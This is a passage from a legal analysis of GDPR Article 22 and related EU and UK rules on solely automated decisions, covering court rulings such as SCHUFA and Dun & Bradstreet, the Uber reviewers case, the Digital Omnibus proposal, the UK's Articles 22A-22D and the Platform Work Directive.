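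| The person has given explicit consent | The same as for a contract |

Under the Working Party's guidelines, an automated decision is not "necessary" for a contract if the controller could achieve the same goal effectively by less intrusive means. Dutch lawyers call this test subsidiarity. A company with tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to remove the irrelevant ones. A lender with 20 applications a week would find it harder to argue that it needs to automate its decisions.

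A company that meets the test must still provide the safeguards. In 2021 Italy's data-protection authority fined the food-delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million, partly for not providing them to its riders. The GDPR is stricter here than the 1995 directive, which required no safeguards if the person got the contract. Bygrave had criticised that gap because someone could get a loan from an automated system and never learn that she qualified for a larger one on better terms.

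The exception for authorising laws is the most important one for public agencies. Recital 71 mentions detecting fraud and tax evasion as possible uses. The claimant has no contract with the agency and could hardly refuse consent, so the agency needs a law that permits it to stop her payment by software alone and that protects her.

Article 22 expressly guarantees a right to contest under two of its three exceptions, but not when EU or member state law authorises the decision. Recital 71 partly fills this gap by listing safeguards that should apply "in any case": specific information, human intervention, a chance to express a view, an explanation of the decision and a chance to challenge it. The Working Party also treats human intervention, expressing a view and contesting as the minimum under all three exceptions. But neither a recital nor regulators' guidance binds a national parliament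 as Article 22 itself does. Lazcoz and de Hert note that member states have chosen different safeguards, so two claimants with identical scores may have different rights in different countries.

Recital 71 adds a right that Article 22 leaves out, the right to an explanation of the particular decision. Articles 13 to 15 separately require controllers to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in solely automated decisions. Whether this includes the reasons for one person's result became disputed. Recital 71 also calls on controllers to reduce errors and prevent discrimination, which helps people who never complain.

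If the decision uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, the controller also needs suitable safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A fraud model that used claimants' medical records would have to meet these conditions even if another law authorised automated stops in general.

Lazcoz and de Hert see contesting the decision as the main right in paragraph 3, and think that human intervention and expressing a view exist to make it effective. Under the regulators' standard, the reviewer must be able to change the decision and must examine all the relevant data, including anything the person adds, so rerunning the model would not be enough.

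Paragraph 3 does not require the controller to keep paying the claimant during the review. A human intervenes only if the person asks, and only after the decision has taken effect. A claimant could use every right in the paragraph and still lose her flat before the reviewer reads the insurer's letter.

### A prohibition or a right to object

Paragraph 1 is worded as a "right", but lawyers have disagreed about whether people must invoke it for it to apply. Suppose an agency uses software alone to stop payments to 1,000 people, no exception applies, and 200 of them ask for a human decision. If paragraph 1 is a prohibition, the agency broke the law 1,000 times, even if every stop was justified. If it is only a right to object, the agency acts lawfully as long as it gives those 200 people a human decision, and the other 800 decisions can stay automated.

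The best argument for reading paragraph 1 as a prohibition is the exception for consent. If the paragraph applied only to people who objected, anyone happy with a machine's decision could just not object, and the exception would be pointless. Recital 71 also describes the exceptions as cases in which automated decisions should be "allowed", which suggests that they are otherwise forbidden.

Thouvenin and colleagues accept that the argument from consent is powerful but conclude that paragraph 1 is a right to object. They rely partly on its wording, which uses the term "right" in the English, French, German, Italian and Spanish versions, and on its place in a chapter called "Rights of the data subject". They also argue that it would be odd to require controllers to tell people about automated decisions covered by paragraph 1 if those decisions were illegal. Supporters of a prohibition can answer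 that this duty concerns decisions allowed by an exception. Thouvenin and colleagues reply that the duty should then have referred to paragraph 2.

Both sides of the debate over whether Article 22 is a prohibition cite a 2016 directive about police data, which explicitly prohibits many automated decisions. Some lawyers argue that the GDPR should be read the same way. Thouvenin and colleagues argue that EU lawmakers would have written an explicit prohibition into the GDPR too if they had wanted one.

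Thouvenin and colleagues also discuss the rule's purpose. They think that people's dignity is better protected if they can choose between a human and a machine, and that a ban would be a poor way to improve quality because automated decisions are often better than human ones. But the argument about choice applies only to people who knew they had one, and this agency's model may not be good even if automated decisions often are.

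The Working Party and most scholars read Article 22(1) as a prohibition. So did the Austrian and Dutch courts that had mentioned the question by 2022, though these courts did not explain why. The Court of Justice took the same view in the SCHUFA case in 2023, and the Commission has since proposed rewording the paragraph in its Digital Omnibus package.

Even as a prohibition, paragraph 1 does not make any judgment non-delegable, since a statute or the person's consent can permit automation. If it were wrong in principle for a machine to accuse someone of fraud, neither would make it right. Under the prohibition, a human must decide unless the law allows otherwise, much like the administrative-law maxim that a delegate may not delegate. The controller therefore needs legal permission before it automates, and the claimant is protected even if she never complains.

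A right to object would be weaker still, because it would treat human judgment as something an agency owes the claimant and that she can give up by staying silent. It would fit a concern with participation better than it would fit the French committee's belief that people have a responsibility to judge one another.

### Contesting a decision under the GDPR

Article 22 expressly states only one of the three principles, contestability, and the GDPR provides most of what that principle requires. The claimant should be told that the agency makes automated decisions and be given information about their logic. The right to contest gives her standing, at least where paragraph 3 applies, and the regulators' standard requires a reviewer who can change the result.

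The duty to answer her argument is less explicit. Bygrave thought that under Article 15 a controller who faced an objection had to review its criteria critically but did not have to change them. The word "contest" in Article 22 suggests that the agency must at least consider whether an insurance payout is income. Article 22 sets no deadline for this and does not expressly require written reasons for rejecting her challenge.

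### Undoing a decision under the GDPR

The GDPR contains no general right to have an automated decision reversed, but contesting a decision would be pointless if nobody could change it. Other rights help to repair the consequences, such as the right under Article 16 for people to have inaccurate data about them corrected and incomplete data completed. The Working Party applies this right to scores as well as to the data used to produce them.

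But a prediction can be accurate and still mislead people about a particular person. In the Working Party's example, a surgery's computer places a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. Even if he never gets the disease, the prediction may have been statistically correct. He can add information but may not be able to have the prediction deleted. Similarly, the claimant can't prove that her score of 0.83 was inaccurate just by proving that she is honest. She has a better case if the score was high because the agency recorded her insurance payout as income.

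If the agency corrects her data, Article 19 requires it to tell the organisations that received the old version, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The housing office would then learn about the mistake, but Article 19 doesn't require it to restore her rent subsidy.

She can also go to court under Article 79 if she thinks the agency has violated her rights by breaking the GDPR, and claim compensation under Article 82 for the harm this caused. Her claim could include the €300 of interest she paid while waiting for her benefit. These rights depend on a breach, so if the agency followed the GDPR and its reviewer made an honest mistake, she would have to seek her money under national benefits law.

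### Subsidiarity and who makes the law

Subsidiarity appears in the GDPR as a reason for having a European law. According to Recital 170, member states acting separately could not adequately achieve equivalent protection and the free flow of data. Subsidiarity also came up during work on the 1995 directive. According to UK Parliament's *Data Protection*, a British minister, Peter Lloyd, told MPs in October 1992 that it would apply to all proposals for Community legislation once the new treaty was in force. He accepted that data could move freely between countries only if they shared some minimum rules.

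In 1990 the Commission proposed to ban telephone companies from building electronic profiles of their subscribers. Bygrave reports that it deleted this clause from later drafts to take account of subsidiarity. Leaving a matter to lower levels of government can therefore give people less protection, unless those levels act.

Article 22 lets each member state decide which automated decisions to authorise by law. But no clause in the GDPR assigns individual decisions to the lowest competent level. If the claimant's town took over the fraud model from the ministry and set its own cut-off, the town would become the controller and owe her the same duties. She would gain no right under Article 22 to have someone at the local office decide her case.

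## How courts and lawmakers have moved the limits of Article 22

The text of Article 22 has not changed since the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, but it covers more than many companies expected. Courts have read "decision" broadly and have refused to accept a company's unsupported claim that a human was involved. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the article, and the EU's lawmakers are still negotiating the bill.

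### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its systems flagged them for fraud. The drivers went to court in Amsterdam and demanded an explanation. Uber answered that Article 22 didn't apply, because a specialist team in Kraków had reviewed the cases before closing the accounts. The district court accepted this argument in 2021.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that Uber had not shown that its reviewers' work was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what qualifications the reviewers had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court therefore treated the closures as solely automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them.

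The court's test was close to the regulators' standard of meaningful involvement. The drivers benefited most from the burden of proof, because Uber had to show that it had met the test. A driver in Birmingham can't find out what a reviewer in Kraków read before clicking, so drivers would nearly always lose if they had to prove that the review wasn't meaningful. The same rule would put a benefits agency at risk if it kept no record of what its caseworkers look at and how often they disagree with the software, because it couldn't prove that they were conscientious even if they were.

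The court also ruled on smaller and more frequent decisions by Uber and its competitor Ola, such as which driver gets a ride and at what fare. Ola also used fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles. The court thought such systems could affect drivers significantly. A €2 lower fare matters little on one ride, but over 100 rides a week it costs the driver €200. The court ordered the companies to explain how the systems worked, despite their appeals to trade secrecy. These rulings don't bind courts in other EU countries, but rulings by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) do.

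### A credit score as a decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to erase some that she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

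The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU ruled that it was, provided that the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it.

The CJEU checked the score against each part of Article 22(1). It considered the concept of a decision broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The score had a significant effect because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

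The judges also saw that a narrower reading would create a gap. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of her score to OQ, because it would not have decided anything. The bank might have to explain it, but generally wouldn't have the information.

The Court also settled two older disputes. It held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it, and that the safeguards in a national law authorising automated decisions must include at least human intervention, a chance to express a view and a right to challenge the decision. A claimant whose payment stops under such a law can now cite the Court as well as recital 71.

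SCHUFA could keep scoring people if it fit within one of the exceptions, and the Wiesbaden court thought that only one provision of German law could authorise its scores. That provision regulates the use of scores but not their production, so the court doubted that it was enough. The CJEU left this question to the German court but added that SCHUFA would be breaking the prohibition if the provision was incompatible with EU law. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court also had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal of OQ's loan.

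### Who must hear the challenge

Suppose a credit bureau, rather than the bank, applies the earlier loan formula, 2 × income in thousands of euros − 5 × missed payments. The bureau gives an applicant 49 points and sends the score to the bank, which refuses anyone below 50. Two of the three missed payments in the applicant's file belong to someone else.

The bureau can correct the file and raise her score to 59, but the bank decides whether to lend, and it can't tell her what went wrong because it has seen only the score of 49. Under the SCHUFA judgment, the score is itself a decision and the bureau is the controller that made it, so the bureau must hear her challenge if it relies on a contract, her consent or an authorising law.

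Whether the bank must hear her too depends on how it decided to refuse the loan. If its software turns down everyone below 50, the refusal looks like a second solely automated decision, and she can contest both. If a loan officer really considered her application, Article 22 gives her no right to contest the refusal. She could then win against the bureau, get her 59 points and still have no loan. The bureau would have to tell the bank about the correction, but the bank might not have to reopen her application.

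Complaints about wrong data or a badly applied formula belong with the bureau. But if an applicant missed three payments because she was in a coma, the bureau's record is correct, and she needs someone at the bank to make an exception. Complaints about the cut-off of 50 also belong with the bank, which chose it. A sensible law would make each company answer for its own part and pass on any complaint that belongs to the other. Otherwise the applicant has to work out how the two companies divide their work before she can complain.

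Another difficulty is that the words "draws strongly" make the bureau's duties depend on how its customers use its scores. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score and another refuses 60. The same score could be a decision when the bureau sends it to the first bank but only information when it sends it to the second. The bureau may not know how heavily each bank relies on the score, though it could ask.

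A high refusal rate among low scorers doesn't prove that the bank follows the score either. If the score is accurate, a careful lender who read every file might also refuse 95 of 100 low scorers. Applicants with low scores but sound files are a better test. If ten such people applied and the bank refused all ten, it was probably following the score.

The judgment could also affect public agencies. If a ministry calculates fraud scores and a town nearly always stops payments to claimants with high scores, the score seems to be a decision, even if a town official signs the letter. It's less clear what happens when one agency does both. The agency can't send the claimant elsewhere, so the argument about a gap is weaker. But the Court also reasoned that a score with a determining role in the outcome is itself a decision, which would apply within a single agency too. On that reading, adding a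 caseworker would not take the score outside Article 22 unless she was really willing to depart from it.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The right to contest a score is of little use to someone who can't find out how the scorer reached it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay.

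The Austrian data-protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that it did not have to disclose more because of trade secrecy. It lost in October 2019 but still told CK nothing new. The city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling nevertheless decided that the company had done enough, so CK took the city to court.

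The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. Yet the operator had turned her down as a bad risk. The Vienna court suspected that the company had described a different calculation from the one it had used. It appointed an expert, who wanted CK to have the formula, the values assigned to her and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's account.

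The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled the dispute over whether people can learn the reasons for their own result. The Court held that they have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, because a person who doesn't understand the reasons for a decision can't effectively contest it. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also states this right.

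The explanation must be short and easy to understand. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that, for profiling like this, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation can miss the error that matters, as it did for the loan applicant with two false payments in her file.

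The CJEU partly dealt with this by pointing to a separate right, under the same article, to see the data itself. An applicant who asks for both the data and an explanation will learn that her file contains three missed payments and that missed payments lower her score, but she may not learn both facts if she asks only for an explanation.

CK's problem was harder, because she had received a short, plain explanation that seemed to be false. A person who is told only which factors mattered has to trust the company, because she cannot repeat the calculation without the formula and her data. The Court insisted that the explanation describe what the company actually did. It said that Dun & Bradstreet would have to account for any difference between the real profile and the one it had sent her, but it did not give her the means to check for herself.

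A judge or regulator may be able to check on CK's behalf. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, because a country can't fix the result of that weighing in advance. This is much better than letting the company decide. But CK may never see the formula, and a judge, who knows less about her life than she does, could miss a wrong figure.

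The other weakness is delay. CK won in October 2019, but the CJEU did not rule until five years and four months later, and it then sent the case back to Vienna. These proceedings concerned only the explanation, so she would still have had to contest the refusal itself. A benefits claimant who would lose her flat within three months needs an explanation in the first month.

### The Commission's rewording

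The Digital Omnibus is a single bill that would amend the GDPR and several other EU digital laws. The Commission published it on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The bill would have replaced Article 22's "right not to be subject to" solely automated decisions with a rule allowing controllers to make them only if a contract made them necessary, a law authorised them or the person explicitly consented. It would also have let a decision count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

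The change from a right to a permission is fairly small, because "you may not do this unless A, B or C" forbids the same things as "you may do this only if A, B or C". The new wording would have confirmed part of the SCHUFA judgment, since a controller without an exception would be breaking the law whether or not anyone objected. But courts usually read exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might have read the conditions of a permission more generously. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected to the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

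The Commission's proposal would have changed the contract exception much more. In their guidelines, regulators tell controllers to prefer less intrusive means, and a human decision is often one of them. A company must therefore first ask whether people could do the work effectively, and it can use the exception only if they couldn't. Under the Commission's wording, it could have used the exception either way.

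A lender with 20 applications a week will struggle to show that it needs software to decide them, because one employee spending 15 minutes on each can finish in five hours. Under the Commission's wording, the lender could automate the decisions immediately, even if that employee had nothing else to do.

The word "necessary" would probably have excluded very little. A bank can't sign a loan contract without first deciding whether to lend, so some decision is always necessary. If only the decision has to be necessary, and not its automation, nearly every lending decision passes the test. A recital in the bill would have kept a weaker test, under which a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. The lender would then have compared automated methods only with each other, not with a decision made by an employee.

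The applicant could still have asked for a human to review the result, so those who complained would have lost little. But if two of the 20 applicants complained, only those two would get a human decision, whereas under the stricter test all 20 would.

The change might also have weakened the SCHUFA judgment in practice. A credit bureau has no contract with the people it scores, but the exception refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", which might include the bank. A bureau that could not rely on a valid national law could argue that its score was necessary for the bank's loan contract. That argument would be easier to win if opponents could not reply that a loan officer might have assessed the applicant instead.

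### The arguments over the change

The stricter test also has a problem, because people can do almost anything if a company hires enough of them. A bank with 10,000 applications a week would need about 63 full-time employees to spend 15 minutes on each. It could afford them, so perhaps its automation isn't strictly necessary either. The guidelines accept automation where human work would be impractical, but they don't specify where that point lies between 20 applications and 10,000. Business groups welcomed the Commission's text because it confirmed that a company may automate even where a human could decide, as long as it meets the article's conditions.

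The complaint about uncertainty is fair, but the Commission's answer goes further than necessary. Lawmakers could have listed what makes human decisions impractical, such as the number of cases or the speed required, without changing the rules for the lender with 20 applications.

Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that trade unions were among the bill's critics. They have a particular reason to care about the contract exception, because it could apply to employment contracts. An employer could argue that it must decide who gets which shift in order to perform the contract, and that it is irrelevant whether a manager could have drawn up the rota. A worker who depends on the job would be in a poor position to object.

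The unions' worries extend beyond Article 22. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute, which found that the bill would weaken workers' data-protection rights and could make misuse of data at work harder to uncover. The Commission also proposed to let controllers refuse access requests from people who abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Uber's drivers used such requests to defend their rights as workers, and CK's right to an explanation comes from the same article as the right of access. An employer might refuse a dismissed driver's request by arguing that he wants his job back and has no real interest in data protection.

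The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, wanted reform but doubted that new wording would achieve much unless regulators also enforced the GDPR differently. In June 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, on the centre's blog Truth on the Market, criticised the EU's governments for moving what was left of several reforms into recitals and regulators' guidance. Recitals aren't binding, but the CJEU relied on recital 71 in both of its judgments on credit scores, so a new recital on automated decisions could still matter a good deal.

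### Where Article 22 stands

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both agree to the bill. Each adopts its own position before they negotiate with the Commission in talks called trilogues.

The governments soon turned against the rewording of Article 22. After a first Council draft appeared in February 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the draft seemed to have dropped the change to the article's structure and the proposed narrower definition of personal data. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* called such removals an important step in the right direction. Business groups were less pleased. The Swedish employers' federation titled its response *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("The Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules") (Svenskt Näringsliv).

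The Council was due to agree its position in late June, but eight governments led by Germany asked for more time. More than 30 business associations had signed a joint appeal over the bill, and in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) the Czech association AAVIT welcomed the delay. The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

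White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council's position keeps the existing definition of personal data and makes it easier to train AI on such data. White mentions no amendment to Article 22 of the GDPR, which fits with the earlier deletion, although a news summary could leave out a small amendment. The privacy group noyb also concentrated its criticism on AI training, arguing in *AI* that the text would let companies use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" without asking anyone. This would affect the data a fraud model learns from, while Article 22 concerns what an agency may do with the model's score.

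Parliament has not yet adopted a position. In June its civil-liberties and industry committees published a joint draft that largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). noyb's *Ranking* analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members have since proposed on the GDPR and online privacy. On 19 November 2026, a year after the Commission published the bill, a coalition that included the French human-rights league LDH urged lawmakers not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

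Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and trilogues can't begin before then. The Commission's wording could return in those negotiations, but neither the early Council drafts nor the committees' draft suggests much support for it. The original Article 22, as the CJEU has interpreted it, therefore still applies in December 2026, and the lender with 20 applications a week still has to explain why its employee can't decide them.

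## Rules on automated decisions outside the GDPR

Several laws outside the GDPR would let the lender with 20 applications a week automate its decisions. These laws differ mainly in what people get by default and what they get only if they complain.

Suppose an agency's software stops 1,000 payments and 200 of the claimants complain. If the law bans such decisions and no exception applies, as can happen under Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, an official has to decide all 1,000 cases. If the law permits the decisions but requires safeguards, as Britain's now does, an official reviews only the 200 cases in which claimants complained. If people have only a right to ask for a review, as in Brazil, the agency must review those 200 cases but may use software to do it.

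### Britain's new permission

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and calls its version the UK GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, they took effect on 5 February 2026 and don't apply to earlier decisions. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data-protection regulator, describes the change as one "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

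The new articles appear in the British text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which puts the European regulators' old standard into statute. The rules still cover only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, but a controller no longer needs a contract, an authorising law or the person's consent for most of them. A British lender with 20 applications a week can therefore automate its decisions on them. It still needs a legal ground for using the applicants' data, but no further ground for automating the decisions.

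Article 22B keeps a ban on solely automated decisions that use sensitive data. A controller may still make such a decision with the person's explicit consent, or if it can show a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. The ban depends on how sensitive the data is, regardless of how much harm the decision does. A fraud model that reads medical records therefore needs special justification, while one that reads only rent and income records doesn't, even though either can cost a claimant €1,000 a month.

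Article 22B also bans solely automated decisions where the controller relies on a "recognised legitimate interest", a new legal ground for purposes such as preventing crime. A controller using this ground doesn't have to weigh its interest in using the data against the person's interests, and lawmakers evidently didn't want it to skip both that weighing and the human decision. But a bank that screens customers for fraud could rely on the older ground of ordinary legitimate interests, do the weighing once for all its customers, and then automate its decisions.

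Article 22C requires controllers to tell people about solely automated decisions made about them and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. This is better than the EU's text in one respect, because the right to contest is express whatever the decision's legal basis. For example, a claimant whose benefit is stopped under an act of Parliament can rely on the article itself to contest the decision.

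The British text also doesn't give the claimant an independent reviewer, since the person who intervenes works for the controller or acts for it. It doesn't require the agency to keep paying her in the meantime or to answer by any particular date. Nor does the article expressly require the agency to change a decision that turns out to be wrong.

British courts also don't have to follow rulings that the CJEU has made since the end of 2020, though they may take them into account. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU held that a credit score is itself a decision, but the new articles don't settle this question. If a British court disagreed with the CJEU, an applicant whom a loan officer refused because of a credit bureau's mistake couldn't use Article 22C to challenge either the bureau, which would have made no decision, or the bank, whose decision would have involved a human.

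### What ministers may redefine

Article 22D lets the government change how these rules work through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers can specify whether a kind of case counts as having meaningful human involvement, and whether a kind of decision counts as having a significant effect. They can also add safeguards, set deadlines for the existing ones, and specify that a practice does not satisfy them.

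Ministers can make the safeguards in Article 22C, such as the right to contest, more demanding, but they can't remove them. Their powers over definitions let them either widen or narrow the range of decisions the safeguards cover. If a minister declared that two minutes with a file counts as meaningful involvement, decisions made that way would lose every safeguard, even though the list of safeguards hadn't changed. A minister could also declare by regulation that a caseworker who sees only a score of 0.83 isn't meaningfully involved, and her agency would then owe claimants all four safeguards.

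For now, organisations have to interpret the wording themselves. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance between 31 March and 29 May. It must also write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026) expected before the end of the year.

The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 about recruitment software. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, it concluded that many employers who automate recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it. For example, if software rejects 450 of 500 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads the other 50 applications, she may feel that she makes all the decisions, even though the software alone rejected 450 people.

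Thirty employers are too few to show how common the mistake is. But it is especially harmful under a law that replaces a ban with safeguards, because an employer that doesn't know it makes automated decisions won't tell the 450 applicants about them, and so the applicants won't know to contest them. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, also reports evidence that organisations apply the test of meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

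### The Joint Committee's objection

On 14 September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, called for stronger protection. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it argues that people often don't know AI is being used in ways that affect them, and that technology companies can too easily pass liability to the less powerful organisations that use their systems. For example, a council that licenses a fraud model answers to claimants as the controller under the UK GDPR, although the firm that built the model may be the only one able to explain or repair it.

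The committee wants the rules on automated decisions in the UK GDPR to be clearer and stronger. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), it says that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" isn't enough to make human involvement meaningful. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must have real permission to act on that view and enough time to do so.

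A caseworker must be both informed and independent, and these are separate requirements. A caseworker who sees only the score is not informed. If she reads the whole file but sees the score of 0.83 first, she may not be independent, because an unexplained €6,000 looks worse to someone who already suspects fraud. To satisfy the committee, an agency might have to hide the score until the caseworker has written down her own view. Few agencies would do this unless required to, since much of the reason for buying a fraud score is to help staff decide where to look.

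In *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, Rijo (2026) counts 20 formal recommendations in the report. They include a dedicated AI Bill, prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a duty to tell people when AI is being used and for what purpose. The committee also wants a single independent regulator. Most of this would require a new act, but ministers could already impose a stricter test of human involvement under Article 22D.

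The government had two months to reply. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), signed by the heads of several campaign groups on 1 December, complains that the government had not replied by the 14 November deadline. The committee's proposals therefore have no legal force, and the permission of February 2026 remains the law.

### Decisions that only a human may take

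The EU's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 covers people who find work through an app or website that organises it, such as drivers and couriers. Its rules on automated systems apply to the self-employed as well as to employees (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, EUR-Lex, 2024).

Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision that restricts, suspends or terminates a worker's account or contract, or that causes the worker equivalent harm. Of all these laws, it most clearly reserves a decision for human judgment. It has none of Article 22's exceptions, so a platform can't avoid it through a contract clause or the worker's consent. Unlike a right to contest, it also applies before the harm happens.

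The list depends more on how much harm a decision does than on the kind of judgment it requires. A human must decide to suspend a courier whose driving licence has expired, even though this requires no insight into anyone's character. Software may still decide which driver gets a ride and at what fare, even if it offers a driver less because passengers rate him as rude. The cases in between depend on what "equivalent detriment" means. A driver who keeps his account but gets no rides for a month has lost as much as a suspended driver. If courts look at effects, a human would have had to make the decision to give him no rides, although perhaps nobody at the platform noticed that a decision was being made.

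Under the rule, software can't block a driver's account even if passengers report at three in the morning that he is drunk, so the platform needs someone on duty who can. A large platform can afford a night shift, but a small one may find it harder. A night worker with 200 alerts to clear could also start confirming the software's recommendations without checking them.

The directive doesn't define what it means for a human to "take" a decision, so the dispute over Uber's reviewers in Kraków could easily recur. But the surrounding rules make rubber-stamping harder to defend. The people who oversee a platform's systems must have the competence, training and authority to override them, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. Neither the EU GDPR nor the UK GDPR protects reviewers in this way. The protection matters because a manager may see only that a caseworker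 who restores 17 payments out of 100 is slower than colleagues who restore none, even if her decisions are right.

The directive also gives platforms less incentive to add a token human, because most of its rights cover decisions that an automated system takes or *supports*. A platform can't avoid explaining a decision by showing that an employee was meaningfully involved, as it might under Article 22.

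### A duty to correct or compensate

Suppose a platform closes a courier's account because its software wrongly flagged a fault in his phone as fraud. Under Article 11 of the EU Platform Work Directive, the platform must give him written reasons by the day the closure takes effect, and the name of a person with whom he can discuss the facts. He or his representative can ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks.

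If the closure infringed his rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks, or offer adequate compensation if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or stopping its use. The article thus requires more than one kind of reversal: a remedy for the courier and a repair of whatever harmed him.

If he usually earns €700 a week, reopening the account after two weeks leaves him €1,400 short. Article 11 offers compensation only where the platform can't correct the decision, and a platform might argue that it corrected the decision by reopening the account. He has a better claim under Article 18, which entitles workers to redress, including compensation for damage, when a platform infringes their rights under the directive.

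The deadline for correction runs, oddly, from "the adoption of the decision". Suppose the platform closes the account on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but if "the decision" means the closure, its time to correct a mistake ran out on 15 March. That reading would be demanding, because platforms would have to look for their own errors without waiting for a complaint. A court might decide instead that the time runs from the end of the review.

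The duty also applies only when a decision infringes the worker's rights, which a mistaken decision may not do. If the contract lets a platform lower a courier's priority for any reason, a wrong ranking may not infringe any of his rights. Article 11 also excludes "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation, broadly those who sell to consumers through a platform in a professional capacity. This may include some self-employed drivers. They would keep the guarantee that a human decides but lose the directive's review and correction, and would have to use the 2019 regulation's complaint procedure instead.

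Data-protection authorities enforce the rules on automated systems as far as they concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher maximum. National courts must also be able to order platforms to disclose evidence, including confidential evidence. Such an order would have helped the Uber drivers, who couldn't know what the reviewers had read.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Because a directive binds governments, a courier in a country that has missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform.

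### Oversight without an appeal

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems as products. It classes some uses as high-risk, including deciding on public benefits, sifting job applicants and scoring people's credit. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. According to Crick, overseers should understand the system's limits and people's tendency to trust machines too much, and, where appropriate, be able to disregard, override or stop an output. Good oversight helps the claimant, but Article 14 gives her no right to make the overseers look at her case.

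Article 86 of the AI Act gives individuals a narrow right. A person can ask for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision if the decision significantly affects her in a way that she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies when an official decided with the system's help, so it covers many cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. But it is only a right to an explanation. A claimant might learn that the model counted her insurance payout as income and would still have nobody to object to under the Act.

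Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone Article 14 until 2 December 2027 for systems used in decisions about benefits, jobs and credit. Article 86 is in a different chapter and was not postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them were postponed, so it is unclear whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

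### From a hearing to an opt-out

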